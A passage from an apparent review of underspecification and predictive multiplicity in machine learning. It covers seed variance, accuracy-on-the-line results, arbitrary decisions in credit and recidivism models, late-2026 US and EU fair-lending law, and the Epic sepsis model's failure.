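All of this is consistent with the argument of D'Amour and colleagues, which starts from models that perform equally well on held-out data. The disagreement is about other data, where Jordan's results favour D'Amour and colleagues. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated their true differences on the ordinary test, the rebuilt version and three shifted collections. He also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing.

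| Pipeline | Tested on | Real standard deviation between seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes | Same source | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | Same source | 0.52 |
| ImageNet | Same source | 0.034 |
| ImageNet | Rebuilt test | 0.071 |
| ImageNet | ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions) | 0.179 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 0.181 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 0.257 |
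| BERT-base, fine-tuned | Same source | 0.21 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | Same source | 2.08 |

On the three shifted collections, the real spread between training runs was five to eight times as large as on the ordinary test. A network that did well on one collection was generally no better than average on the others. The main exception was a weak correlation between ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which both contain many sketches. Jordan describes shift as an exception to his main finding and leaves the reason open.

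The differences are still small in absolute terms. Among fifty networks, the best and worst on drawings would differ by a little over one point, while the best and worst of D'Amour's fifty differed by roughly eleven on pixelated photographs. The type of shift evidently matters a great deal, and the choice of network and training settings may matter too. A one-point difference is real, but it is unlikely to explain why a product failed.

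The BERT-large result supports the first view less strongly than it appears to. Accuracy varied by more than 15 points between seeds, and nearly all of that variation was real. But the runs that did badly on one set of held-out sentences also did badly on another, so ordinary validation would catch them. The same applies to the networks that Jordan stopped training after four passes. These pipelines are unstable, which is a different problem from producing models that validation can't tell apart. BERT-base varied much less between seeds, and picking its best 15% of seeds on the validation set gained only 0.09 points on the test set.

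### Accuracy on the line

The sceptic's second argument is that held-out accuracy is a good guide to accuracy elsewhere. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared the two for more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on its own held-out test against its accuracy on shifted data. The points fell close to a straight line once the researchers had rescaled both axes with the probit function, Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 95% becomes 1.64). The relation is

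Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy) + b,

where the slope a and the offset b depend on the shift but not on the model.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) fits a line to probit-transformed accuracies on the original CIFAR-10 test and one of the rebuilt tests, with slope a = 0.842 and intercept b = −0.216. By this fit, a model that scores 95% on the original test should score about 88% on the rebuilt one, and one that scores 90% should score about 81%.

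Miller and colleagues found such lines for the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests, for other collections with the same classes, and for images with added fog or brightness. They also found them for computer-drawn objects under new lighting and for satellite photographs taken in later years. The line usually accounted for more than 94% of the variation in new accuracy (an R² above 0.94). The fit was weaker for photographs from wildlife cameras at new locations, where R² was 0.88 for pretrained models and 0.54 for models trained from scratch.

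They also conjecture that, for some of these shifts, every model trained in the standard way on the original data lies within one percentage point of the line. If so, two models with equal held-out accuracy could differ by at most two points on the new data, and picking the better one would gain little.

Miller and colleagues explain the lines with a simplified case. Each image is a point in a space of d dimensions, the two classes form round clouds, and a linear classifier separates them along some direction. The new setting changes the size of the clouds and the distance between them, and moves them in a random direction. When d is large, a random direction is almost at right angles to the one the classifier uses, so the movement hardly affects the classifier. All the classifiers then lose accuracy by the same rule, and they prove that departures from the line shrink in proportion to 1/√d.

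The proof requires the direction of the shift to be unrelated to the classifiers. That seems reasonable for a rebuilt photo collection, but less so for a hospital, where a new scanner might change a feature that some models rely on.

### Agreement on the line

A hospital usually can't check whether accuracy follows a line under its own shift, because it would need correct labels for the new patients. Baek and colleagues instead measured how often two models give the same answer, which requires no labels. They found that when accuracy follows a line, the agreement between pairs of neural networks does too, with nearly the same slope and offset.

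A team can therefore run several networks on unlabelled images from the new site, fit the agreement line, and use it to estimate a model's accuracy there from its held-out accuracy. On the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, the agreement line has a = 0.857 and b = −0.205. For a model with 95% held-out accuracy, it predicts 88.6%, while the accuracy line, which needs labels, predicts 87.9%. Across the shifts where the pattern held, the average error of the estimates was at most two percentage points.

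| Shift | R² for accuracy | R² for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt CIFAR-10 test | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet test | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Satellite photographs, later years | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Wildlife cameras, new locations | 0.738 | 0.424 |
| Camelyon17 tissue images, new hospital | 0.263 | 0.226 |

The last two rows are also useful, because a team that sees a poor fit for agreement knows that held-out accuracy may be a poor guide. The slopes match only for neural networks, and nobody has fully explained the match.

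A later comparison, *ODP-Bench* (2025), tested many methods for predicting accuracy on shifted data. They failed on datasets whose groups involve strong spurious correlations (misleading associations, such as the one between surgical ink and cancer). The failure disappeared when the researchers instead grouped pictures by the kind of object shown, and one method based on agreement then had rank correlations between 0.68 and 0.92. The methods seem least reliable when some models depend on a misleading association and others don't, the case that most worries D'Amour's side.

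### Bad data as the main cause

If a model's accuracy on validation data reliably predicts its accuracy on shifted data, most of the damage comes from the shift itself, and the remedy is better data or a more accurate model. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) offered some early support for this view. On seven collections of images from several sources, carefully run standard training did as well as the best methods designed to cope with unfamiliar data.

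Other researchers trace failures to the training data. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied linear classifiers on tasks so easy that one would expect the classifiers to succeed. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the classifiers still relied on misleading features because these features create geometric and statistical skews in the data. The random seed has very little influence on a linear classifier. When Jordan repeatedly trained one on CIFAR-10, its accuracy varied by less than 0.01 points. The failures that Nagarajan and colleagues describe would therefore recur with almost any seed.

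Wrong labels can do even more harm. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the usual trend, so that models with higher held-out accuracy do worse elsewhere. A badly chosen target has a similar effect. Suppose a hospital's records mark patients as healthy when nobody has tested them for a disease. Every run will learn to predict who gets tested, and this will raise its held-out score because the test labels contain the same mistake.

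These studies show that bad data can cause failures even when the choice of seed plays no part. They don't measure how often this happens in released products, so the claim that data and shift cause most of the damage remains a judgment. It is plausible, because in the diabetic eye study by Boumeshed and colleagues, accuracy fell by much more than it varied between seeds.

### Replies from the other side

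A close fit across thousands of models can hide differences among those with the same held-out score. R² measures the scatter around the line relative to the overall spread of accuracies, which is wide when the collection includes both crude and excellent models. Suppose two-thirds of the models score between 69% and 93% on the new data. A typical model near the middle would then lie about 0.9 points off the line with an R² of 0.995, and about three points off with an R² of 0.94, the lowest of the good fits. Some of that scatter is sampling noise, but it includes every difference on the new data among ten models with equal held-out scores, because the line predicts the same accuracy for all of them.

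Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images weakened the relation to an R² of 0.44, but when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images, R² was 0.93. On the Camelyon17 tissue images, models with 95% held-out accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital.

This range remained almost as wide when the researchers averaged each type of model over ten runs, which means much of it must come from the choice of model rather than the seed. That is a problem for anyone relying on held-out accuracy, but it doesn't show that seeds matter much. Teney, Oh and colleagues separated the possible causes more carefully in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022). They took ten networks pretrained with different seeds and retrained only the last layer of each,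 using ten further seeds and one to ten passes through the data. The retraining seed made little difference, as in Teney's earlier experiment, but the pretraining seed changed accuracy at the new hospital while held-out accuracy stayed similar. An experiment that varies the seed only in the last stage of training can therefore miss most of the seed's effect.

For nearly all of the ten networks, further training slightly raised held-out accuracy and lowered accuracy at the new hospital. The researchers found similar inverse relations, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets. They argue that earlier studies missed the pattern because they compared models at a fixed training length and pooled networks whose overall accuracy differed.

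An inverse relation between held-out accuracy and performance elsewhere weakens the claim that held-out accuracy is a safe guide, but it isn't evidence of underspecification. Teney and colleagues call its cause misspecification, meaning that the training objective conflicts with good performance elsewhere. The best model for the new hospital has a lower held-out score, so it isn't among the equally validated models. This resembles the surgical-ink example and fits the sceptic's claim that the data and the target are to blame.

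The newest objection is that averages can hide failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on four public collections of chest X-rays to tell normal images from abnormal ones. They then tested the models on a fifth collection of 71,433 images. Models with higher held-out accuracy also tended to be more accurate on the fifth collection as a whole, with a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then used a computer search to look for images on which this relation reversed, and found 55,000, about three-quarters of the collection, on which the correlation was −0.60.

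The two results are compatible, because a large gain on a few images can outweigh a small loss on many. If a better model loses one point on 77% of the images but gains ten on the other 23%, its average still rises by about 1.5 points. Randomly chosen subsets kept the positive relation, and the most frequently misclassified images showed almost no relation, so difficult images alone don't explain the reversal. The researchers also checked the reversal on models they had not used in the search. But it varied greatly between datasets, and for one collection of photographs and drawings the reversed subset was only 6% of the images.

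This is good evidence that an average can hide a reversal. What a hospital should do about it is less clear, because a search for images with a negative relation may not return a recognisable group of patients. The chest X-ray subset differed only modestly from the full collection in its mix of conditions. For example, one category of pleural disease (disease of the lining of the lungs) appeared in 68% of the subset and 61% of the whole. In MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi warns that the model with the best average performance could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. A correlation of −0.60 supports a weaker claim, that models with better average performance tend to do worse on those images.

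Researchers also dispute whether the usual benchmarks are a fair sample. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that a dataset can test whether models rely on misleading features only if those features change in a way that hurts the models that use them. They derive conditions for such a test, under which accuracy on the original data should not have a strong positive correlation with accuracy on the shifted data. Most of the popular benchmarks do show that correlation, so they conclude that these benchmarks leave out the shifts that matter. If they are right, the many strong correlations are weak evidence about how models perform in hospitals, and so is the success of standard training that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reported on similar benchmarks.

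### Twenty runs at a new site

Suppose a team trains one pipeline twenty times, changing only the seed, and all twenty models score about 90% on the held-out test. The team then tests them on 2,000 labelled scans from a new hospital, where they average 80%. People on both sides would expect some drop, but they would disagree about how the twenty scores spread around 80%.

If calibration still holds at the new hospital, luck alone gives a standard deviation of √(0.2/4,000), or 0.7 points, and the best and worst of the twenty models should be about 2.6 points apart. The sceptic predicts a gap not much larger than this. The sceptic also expects the models that do best on one half of the scans to be little better than average on the other half, as in Jordan's experiment. If the sceptic is right, trying more seeds would waste money, and the team should examine the scanner, the labels and the training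 data.

D'Amour's side predicts that some models would stay near 90% while others fell to perhaps 70%, and that the same models would lead on both halves, so the team could keep a good one. Calibration may well fail in an unfamiliar hospital, where all the runs can be wrong about the same patients, but the independent-errors formula doesn't require calibration. The team can count how many of the twenty models get each scan wrong and use those counts to calculate how much the scores should vary by chance.

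The differences between training runs could also be real but much smaller than the average loss. The best of twenty models is typically about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. In the diabetic eye study, where kappa fell by 0.47 and the standard deviation between seeds was 0.057, picking the best of twenty would recover about 0.11. That would be a useful gain, but more than three-quarters of the loss would remain.

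Even if the sceptic is right, the models are not interchangeable for individual patients. In a calibrated two-class pipeline, two runs disagree on a patient with probability 2q(1 − q), where q is the probability that a run predicts the first class for that patient. This is also the error rate. Any two of the twenty models would therefore disagree on about one in ten of the original hospital's patients, even if their true accuracy were identical.

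## The view that arbitrary decisions are a harm in themselves

If the model put into service was chosen by chance, then so was the decision on a loan, job or bail for anyone whom one model would accept and another refuse. Some researchers and lawyers regard this as a harm in itself, even if the chosen model is as accurate as its held-out score indicated. Stress tests would not fully answer this objection, because two models can pass every test and still disagree about an individual.

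### Counting the people affected

Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants and two models that predict whether each will repay. Each model is wrong about 1,000 applicants, so both are 90% accurate, and they share 500 of these errors. Because each prediction is yes or no, the models agree when both are wrong and disagree when only one is. Each model is wrong alone about 500 applicants, so the outcome for 1,000 applicants depends on which model the lender uses. Each model is right about half of those 1,000, so the lender cannot choose between them on accuracy.

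In general, if the models' error rates are e₁ and e₂ and they share a fraction s of cases as errors, they disagree on

e₁ + e₂ − 2s

of all cases. With no shared errors, the lender's models would disagree about 2,000 people, and with identical errors about nobody. Two accuracy scores limit the disagreement but don't determine it.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proposed two measures of the problem. Both start from a baseline model, normally the most accurate one, and compare it with every competing model whose error rate is at most ε higher. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of people whose predictions would change if the developer replaced the baseline with a single competitor. *Ambiguity* is the share of people for whom at least one competitor's prediction differs from the baseline's.

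Ambiguity can be much larger than discrepancy. If the lender finds a third, equally accurate model that disagrees with the first about a different 1,000 applicants, discrepancy stays at 10% but ambiguity rises to 20%. Marx and colleagues construct an extreme case with 100 people and four models that are each 75% accurate. Any two of the models disagree about 50 people, and no person gets the same prediction from all four.

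Discrepancy, the largest share of decisions that switching models could change, provably can't exceed twice the baseline model's error rate plus ε, the increase in error allowed when switching. If a lender's model has a 10% error rate and the lender tolerates an increase of one percentage point, switching models could therefore reverse at most 21% of its decisions.

### Evidence from courts and prisons

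Marx and colleagues applied both measures to eight American datasets on whether defendants or released prisoners were arrested again or failed to appear in court. With a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. One dataset came from the news organisation ProPublica and covered people scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. Its ambiguity was 44% and its discrepancy was 17%.

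In a related dataset on violent crime, competing models gave conflicting predictions more often for African-Americans (72.9%) than for white people (37.2%).

These figures describe what a developer could get, which may differ greatly from what ordinary retraining would produce. For each person, the researchers searched for the most accurate linear model that reversed the prediction. When they instead trained 1,100 models with a standard program and varied its usual settings, ambiguity on the COMPAS data was only 10% and discrepancy 7%. The baseline models were also wrong in roughly a third of cases, so models with similar accuracy could disagree often.

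The result was milder for a system in actual use. Since 2009, prisons in Catalonia have used a scoring system called RisCanvi to predict whether a prisoner will return to prison after release. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built 78 possible replacements with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups, and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random agreed about a given person 91% of the time, even though they weighted the prisoners' characteristics very differently.

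Agreement could have been much lower. Singh and Castillo derive the minimum agreement for any set of models, which is about 1 − 2e(1 − e) for a large set with average error rate e. If the 78 models had an average error rate of about 35% on the test cases, as Singh and Castillo's basic scoring model did, the minimum would be roughly 54%. The models mostly made the same errors and disagreed about people close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo suggest that extra requirements may have increased agreement, such as excluding any model in which progress in rehabilitation raised a prisoner's risk score.

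| Data | Models compared | Disagreement between two models | People with conflicting predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | All linear models within one point of the best | 17% (largest) | 44% |
| COMPAS | 1,100 from a standard program | 7% (largest) | 10% |
| Catalan prisons | 78 | 9% (average) | about 30% |

Singh and Castillo conclude that multiplicity need not be severe. That seems fair for any one pair of models, but about 560 of the 1,881 people (30%) would have received a different prediction from at least one of the 78 models. A prison service planning to replace its model needs the 9% figure, but the 30% figure is more relevant to a prisoner who asks whether any equally good model would have been more favourable.

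Improving models' accuracy may not make their decisions less arbitrary. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) show in *Model Multiplicity* that models must converge as they approach the best possible predictor, but they argue that real models are still far from it. Developers often gain accuracy by using more complex models, which are more sensitive to chance in training, so disagreement between models may grow as average accuracy improves. However, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that larger, more accurate models disagreed less in medicine.

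All these figures count predictions, so they may overstate the number of arbitrary decisions where a person has the final say. Judges, loan officers and admissions staff may overrule a model, especially in a borderline case. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, points out that earlier research generally did not test whether differences between models affect the decisions people make.

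### Retraining and flipped decisions

If the lender in the example switches from its first model to its second at a scheduled update, it reverses 1,000 decisions. This corrects 500 errors and introduces 500 new ones, so accuracy stays at 90%. Researchers call such reversals churn, and *The Many Faces of Multiplicity in ML*, by Ganesh and Watson-Daniels, links them to multiplicity. Some reversals after a real update are justified, since the new model has usually learned from newer data, but others come only from chance in retraining.

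Frequent retraining gives some people another chance. Suppose one in five equally accurate models would approve a certain applicant, and the lender draws a new model every quarter. The chance that at least one of the year's four models approves the application is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. An applicant who can wait and reapply might benefit from this, but a defendant with a single bail hearing can't.

### One model at many firms

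Arbitrary decisions do more harm when many firms use the same model. Suppose a creditworthy applicant applies to ten lenders, and one in five equally accurate models would refuse them. If each lender independently picks one of these models at random, the applicant can expect two refusals, and the chance that all ten lenders refuse is about one in ten million (0.2¹⁰). If all ten buy the same model, the expected number of refusals is still two, but the chance that all ten refuse rises to 20%.

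Black and colleagues see some benefit in multiplicity, because lenders that each pursue accuracy may end up with different models. But they warn that firms can converge if they buy from the same vendor or rely on the same credit scores.

Variety among models also helps only the people about whom the models differ. In the lender's case, both models were wrong about the same 500 applicants, so any creditworthy person among them would also be refused by a lender that used the other model. Real lenders train on similar records, so their errors probably overlap too, and the chance of being refused by every lender would then be well above one in ten million.

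### Explanations that depend on the seed

US credit law requires lenders to tell unsuccessful applicants the main reasons for a refusal, partly so that they can improve their chances next time. Those reasons can depend on which model the lender's training process happened to produce.

Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, trained 1,000 neural networks on each of five financial datasets, changing only the seed that set the starting weights. They applied standard explanation methods, which rank the inputs by their influence on a prediction. Networks that performed about equally well could yield markedly different explanations for the same person. An applicant might spend a year paying off debt because one model's explanation ranked debt first, and then find that the retrained model depends more on the length of the credit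 history.

Ley and colleagues left out two common training techniques, dropout and weight decay, because they might have limited the variation. A lender that uses these techniques may therefore see less variation. Averaging networks made the explanations more consistent, but plain averaging needed many of them. The researchers also generated extra networks with little computation by slightly altering the weights of trained ones, or by following paths between pairs of them along which performance stayed nearly constant. Combining these two methods improved consistency by up to five times as much as plain averaging of the same number of trained networks.

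Models that make the same predictions can have different explanations for them. Black and colleagues cite two credit models that make identical predictions for everyone in the data, but the explanations attribute one model's predictions to gender and the other's to income and tax payments. Ambiguity and discrepancy would both be zero here, so measuring them would not reveal the problem.

### Whether an arbitrary decision wrongs anyone

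The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that an isolated arbitrary decision wrongs nobody. A model applies the same rule to every applicant, so its decisions aren't arbitrary in the sense of following no rule. They think the most plausible complaint against a lender is that its model serves its own aims badly, but a lender doesn't owe it to applicants to pursue profit efficiently. It may wrong them by breaking a promise about its criteria or by discriminating on race, but arbitrariness isn't what makes those acts wrong.

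Creel and Hellman argue that the moral problem begins when many employers or lenders use the same tool and shut the same people out of a whole area of life. Exclusion on that scale needs a justification even when the tool is accurate, and there is none when the tool is arbitrary. They recommend spreading the errors across different people, for example by picking a model at random for each decision from a set of good ones.

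Black and colleagues disagree. They argue that a refused applicant can ask why the lender used this model when an equally accurate one would have approved the application, and the lender can't answer that its model was the most accurate. They also point out that US credit laws seem designed to prevent careless decisions whether or not the applicant can go elsewhere. These laws are better evidence of what legislators wanted than of a moral wrong, since a law might forbid arbitrary decisions mainly because they make prejudice easier to hide.

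The two sides can interpret the same fact in opposite ways. Black and colleagues cite a study of 500,000 credit files in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three main credit bureaus. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale took this as a sign that the assessments were arbitrary. But because of the same variation, someone with one bad score might still get a loan from a lender that uses a different bureau.

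A lottery can be a fair way to choose among people with equal claims, as when authorities allocate public housing and there are more deserving applicants than homes. A defender of current practice might say that a random seed works the same way. Black and colleagues accept that chance can be fair, but they distinguish deliberately leaving a decision to chance from making a choice without noticing. A lender that trains one model and releases it has usually made its choice without noticing.

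They describe three deliberate alternatives:

- A majority vote among many good models gives each person a stable answer, which suits a government that must treat people consistently.
- A fresh random draw for each decision suits minor, repeated choices such as which advertisement to show.
- A single random draw by each firm suits lending and hiring, where it keeps competitors from all using the same model.

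The comparison with a lottery is persuasive when the good is scarce and the evidence can't separate the candidates. It is much less persuasive for bail or parole, where releasing one person doesn't usually require detaining another. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 models produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. Compared with their basic scoring model, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly predicted to return from 43.0% to 27.8%. But the share of reoffenders it missed rose from 17.0% to 31.1%, which is a real cost to public safety. (The model now in use missed 84.3%.)

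Overall accuracy also rose, from 64.6% to 71.2%, but part of that gain may be specific to this dataset. About 55% of the people in the training set had returned to prison, compared with 29% in the test set, because the researchers could not yet confirm which of the more recently released people had stayed out. Models trained on such data tend to predict too many returns, so other ways of lowering the scores might also have improved accuracy.

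### Choosing a fairer model

Multiplicity also lets developers pick, from many equally accurate models, the one that treats groups most equally. Black and colleagues cite research showing that this is possible in criminal justice, housing and education. Like D'Amour and Heller, they want developers to write down their requirements and discard models that fail, but they also want a recorded reason for each requirement. For a loan model, the requirements might be 95% accuracy, inputs drawn only from recent banking activity, and nearly equal approval rates for good borrowers in each group.

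The gain from searching among models with similar scores can be modest. Singh and Castillo searched among models within one percentage point of their best score and found one whose largest gap in error rates between groups was about five points on the 2019 releases. On the same releases, their basic models had average gaps of 2.5 points for one type of error and 5.9 for the other, so most of the improvement appeared in the training data.

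Choosing by fairness doesn't remove arbitrariness either. Marx and colleagues looked for the COMPAS models with the smallest accuracy gap between African-Americans and other groups, and found 102 models whose gap was within one percentage point of the smallest. They recommend that developers publish ambiguity and discrepancy alongside the error rate, so that the people affected can contest the choice of model. They also suggest that developers consider giving people with conflicting predictions the favourable one, or not using the model at all.

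Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) go further in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. Because an equally good model with a smaller effect on disadvantaged groups will often exist, they argue that companies that use algorithms in housing, employment and credit should have a legal duty to search for one and adopt it.

An applicant who loses out when a company switches to the fairer model may object. The legal scholar Pauline Kim, a co-author of that article, has argued elsewhere that the objection fails because nobody is entitled to have a particular model chosen over an equally accurate one. This is a strong defence of searching for fairer models, but it also weakens the complaint of someone rejected because the company happened to pick one equally accurate model over another, since that person isn't entitled to the other model either. Such a person can still demand a reason for the choice.

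### The law in late 2026

In the United States, the legal pressure to search for a fairer model comes mainly from the doctrine of disparate impact, which can make a practice unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even without intent to discriminate. Official commentary on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act used to apply the doctrine to lending, with an exception for practices that met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably serve as well. Black, Raghavan and Barocas took this to mean that a lender ran a legal risk if it passed over the least discriminatory of several equally accurate models.

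That federal pressure has largely ended. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule removing disparate impact from its regulations under the Act. The rule took effect on July 21 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). The bureau had already stopped using the doctrine in its supervision and enforcement (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, Berry reported in August 2026 in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

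The courts may still restore the old rule. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes a pending suit in the District of Columbia that seeks to vacate the new rule. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed a separate suit in Massachusetts on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from an organisation representing the plaintiffs.

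As of May 2026, mortgage lenders still faced disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, according to LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). Some states have moved in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. New Jersey's new rules prohibit a practice with a disparate impact if a less discriminatory alternative would achieve the same interest (Holland & Knight, 2026). Illinois has enacted a similar test for credit, under which a challenged lender must itself show that no less discriminatory alternative would do, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Illinois Enacts Disparate Impact Standard for Credit Decisions* (2026). A lender that has never compared its model with others may find that hard to show.

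These laws protect groups, so they offer little to an applicant who was refused by chance and whose group fared no worse than any other. Black, Raghavan and Barocas point out that, without a disparate impact, federal credit law requires the lender only to explain the refusal, not to justify its choice of model.

The European Union regulates some of these systems more directly. Its AI Act classes systems that predict reoffending as high-risk and requires them to be suitably accurate, robust and resilient to inconsistencies. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. As Singh and Castillo summarise them, the Act's requirements don't expressly include searching among equally accurate models. EU discrimination law also requires the complainant to produce the initial evidence, and a prisoner who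 can't see the scoring rule is unlikely to know that an equally accurate model would have given a lower score.

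## Whether real failures can be traced to underspecification

Many experiments have shown that models that do equally well in validation can behave differently afterward. It is much harder to show that this caused a particular product to fail. An investigator has to take a model that passed its maker's tests but did badly in use, and find out whether the same pipeline could just as easily have produced one that worked.

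### What twenty retrainings could show

The direct way to test whether a failure comes from underspecification is to rerun the training pipeline, say twenty times with different seeds, and check whether every model with the same held-out score as the released one also fails where it did.

The released model is the result of one training run, but its failure is only weak evidence about the cause. A structural fault makes every run fail, while underspecification makes only some fail, so a single failure slightly favours the structural explanation. For example, if half of an underspecified pipeline's runs would fail, one failure doubles the odds that the cause is structural.

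More runs separate the two explanations quickly. If a share h of a pipeline's runs would hold up, the chance that n runs all fail is

(1 − h)ⁿ.

If one training run in five would avoid the failure, five retrainings still have a 33% chance of all failing, but twenty have only about a 1% chance. Twenty failures would therefore make it unlikely that more than about one run in seven would avoid it. They would not rule out a good model that turns up less often, or one that changing the random seed never produces.

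The main published accounts of the three cases below don't include this experiment, so we have to judge its likely result from how each model worked and what else could have caused the failure.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, a response to infection that damages the body's organs, kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*. Epic Systems, which supplies records software to more than half of US hospitals, built a model that scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic developed the model with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

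In Epic's own validation, its sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In 2021 a University of Michigan team measured 0.63 on nearly 40,000 hospitalisations, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a news item from the university's health-policy institute. The model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, but only 12% of those patients had sepsis, and it missed two-thirds of the patients who did. Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

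Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by then. An earlier warning had come from Colorado, where a health system licensed it in 2017. Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, found an AUROC of 0.73 there, compared with 0.62 for the hospitals' existing warning score. But the model typically reached its alert threshold seven hours after the first lactate test, a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. The study that drew wide attention appeared about four years after the model's early use in hospitals.

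The Michigan team blamed a badly chosen target. Epic identified sepsis cases from hospital billing, although billing practices vary, and dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, so a model trained this way can score well by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered, using 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. The AUROC was 0.87 when they used every score up to discharge. It fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they also removed scores from after the first sign of treatment. In about 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test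 or treatment before the patient met the criteria.

In a later study of four health systems (last row of the table), the original model's results ranged from poor to better than Epic's own figures. The rows are not strictly comparable because the evaluators identified sepsis in different ways.

| Evaluation of the original model | How evaluators identified sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's own | Billing codes | 0.76–0.83 |
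| Five Colorado hospitals, 2017 | Diagnosis codes | 0.73 |
| Michigan, 2018–2019 | Clinical criteria | 0.63 |
| Michigan, 2018–2020, before signs of treatment | Clinical criteria | 0.47 |
| Four health systems, 2023–2025 | Clinical criteria | 0.65–0.84 |

Epic offered another explanation, poor calibration, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* (2021). Rescaling the scores or moving the threshold would change the number of alerts and missed cases but would not raise the AUROC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients.

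### Why retraining would probably not have rescued it

The original model was a penalised logistic regression, a simple method that gives each input one weight. A common version of it chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)) + λ Σ wⱼ².

Here xᵢ holds the measurements of patient i, yᵢ is +1 if the patient had sepsis and −1 if not, and λ sets how strongly the method discourages large weights. This function has a single lowest point, so training ends at the same weights wherever it starts. The weights can vary a little with other penalties, or if λ is chosen using a random split of the data. Even so, twenty models retrained on the same records with new seeds would almost certainly have failed in the same way.

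Changing the seed is a narrow test, however. Marx and colleagues showed with the COMPAS data that linear models with almost the same accuracy can disagree about many people. Epic might in principle have found a model that validated equally well but relied less on antibiotics. But the onset of sepsis was dated from the clinician's own intervention, so removing the clues to that intervention should have lowered the validation score. A better model would then have scored worse in validation, which would make the failure structural rather than a result of underspecification.

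Removing those clues would not have been enough. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without the doctors' orders. Its AUROC was 0.60 before patients met the criteria for sepsis and 0.51 before signs of treatment. It depended less on the doctors than Epic's model did, but it gave no useful early warning either.

### One set of weights, many hospitals

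The original model had static coefficients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so every hospital ran the same weights. Differences between training runs therefore can't explain its uneven results between hospitals, though those results might look like underspecification.

Differences between patients are a better explanation. IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

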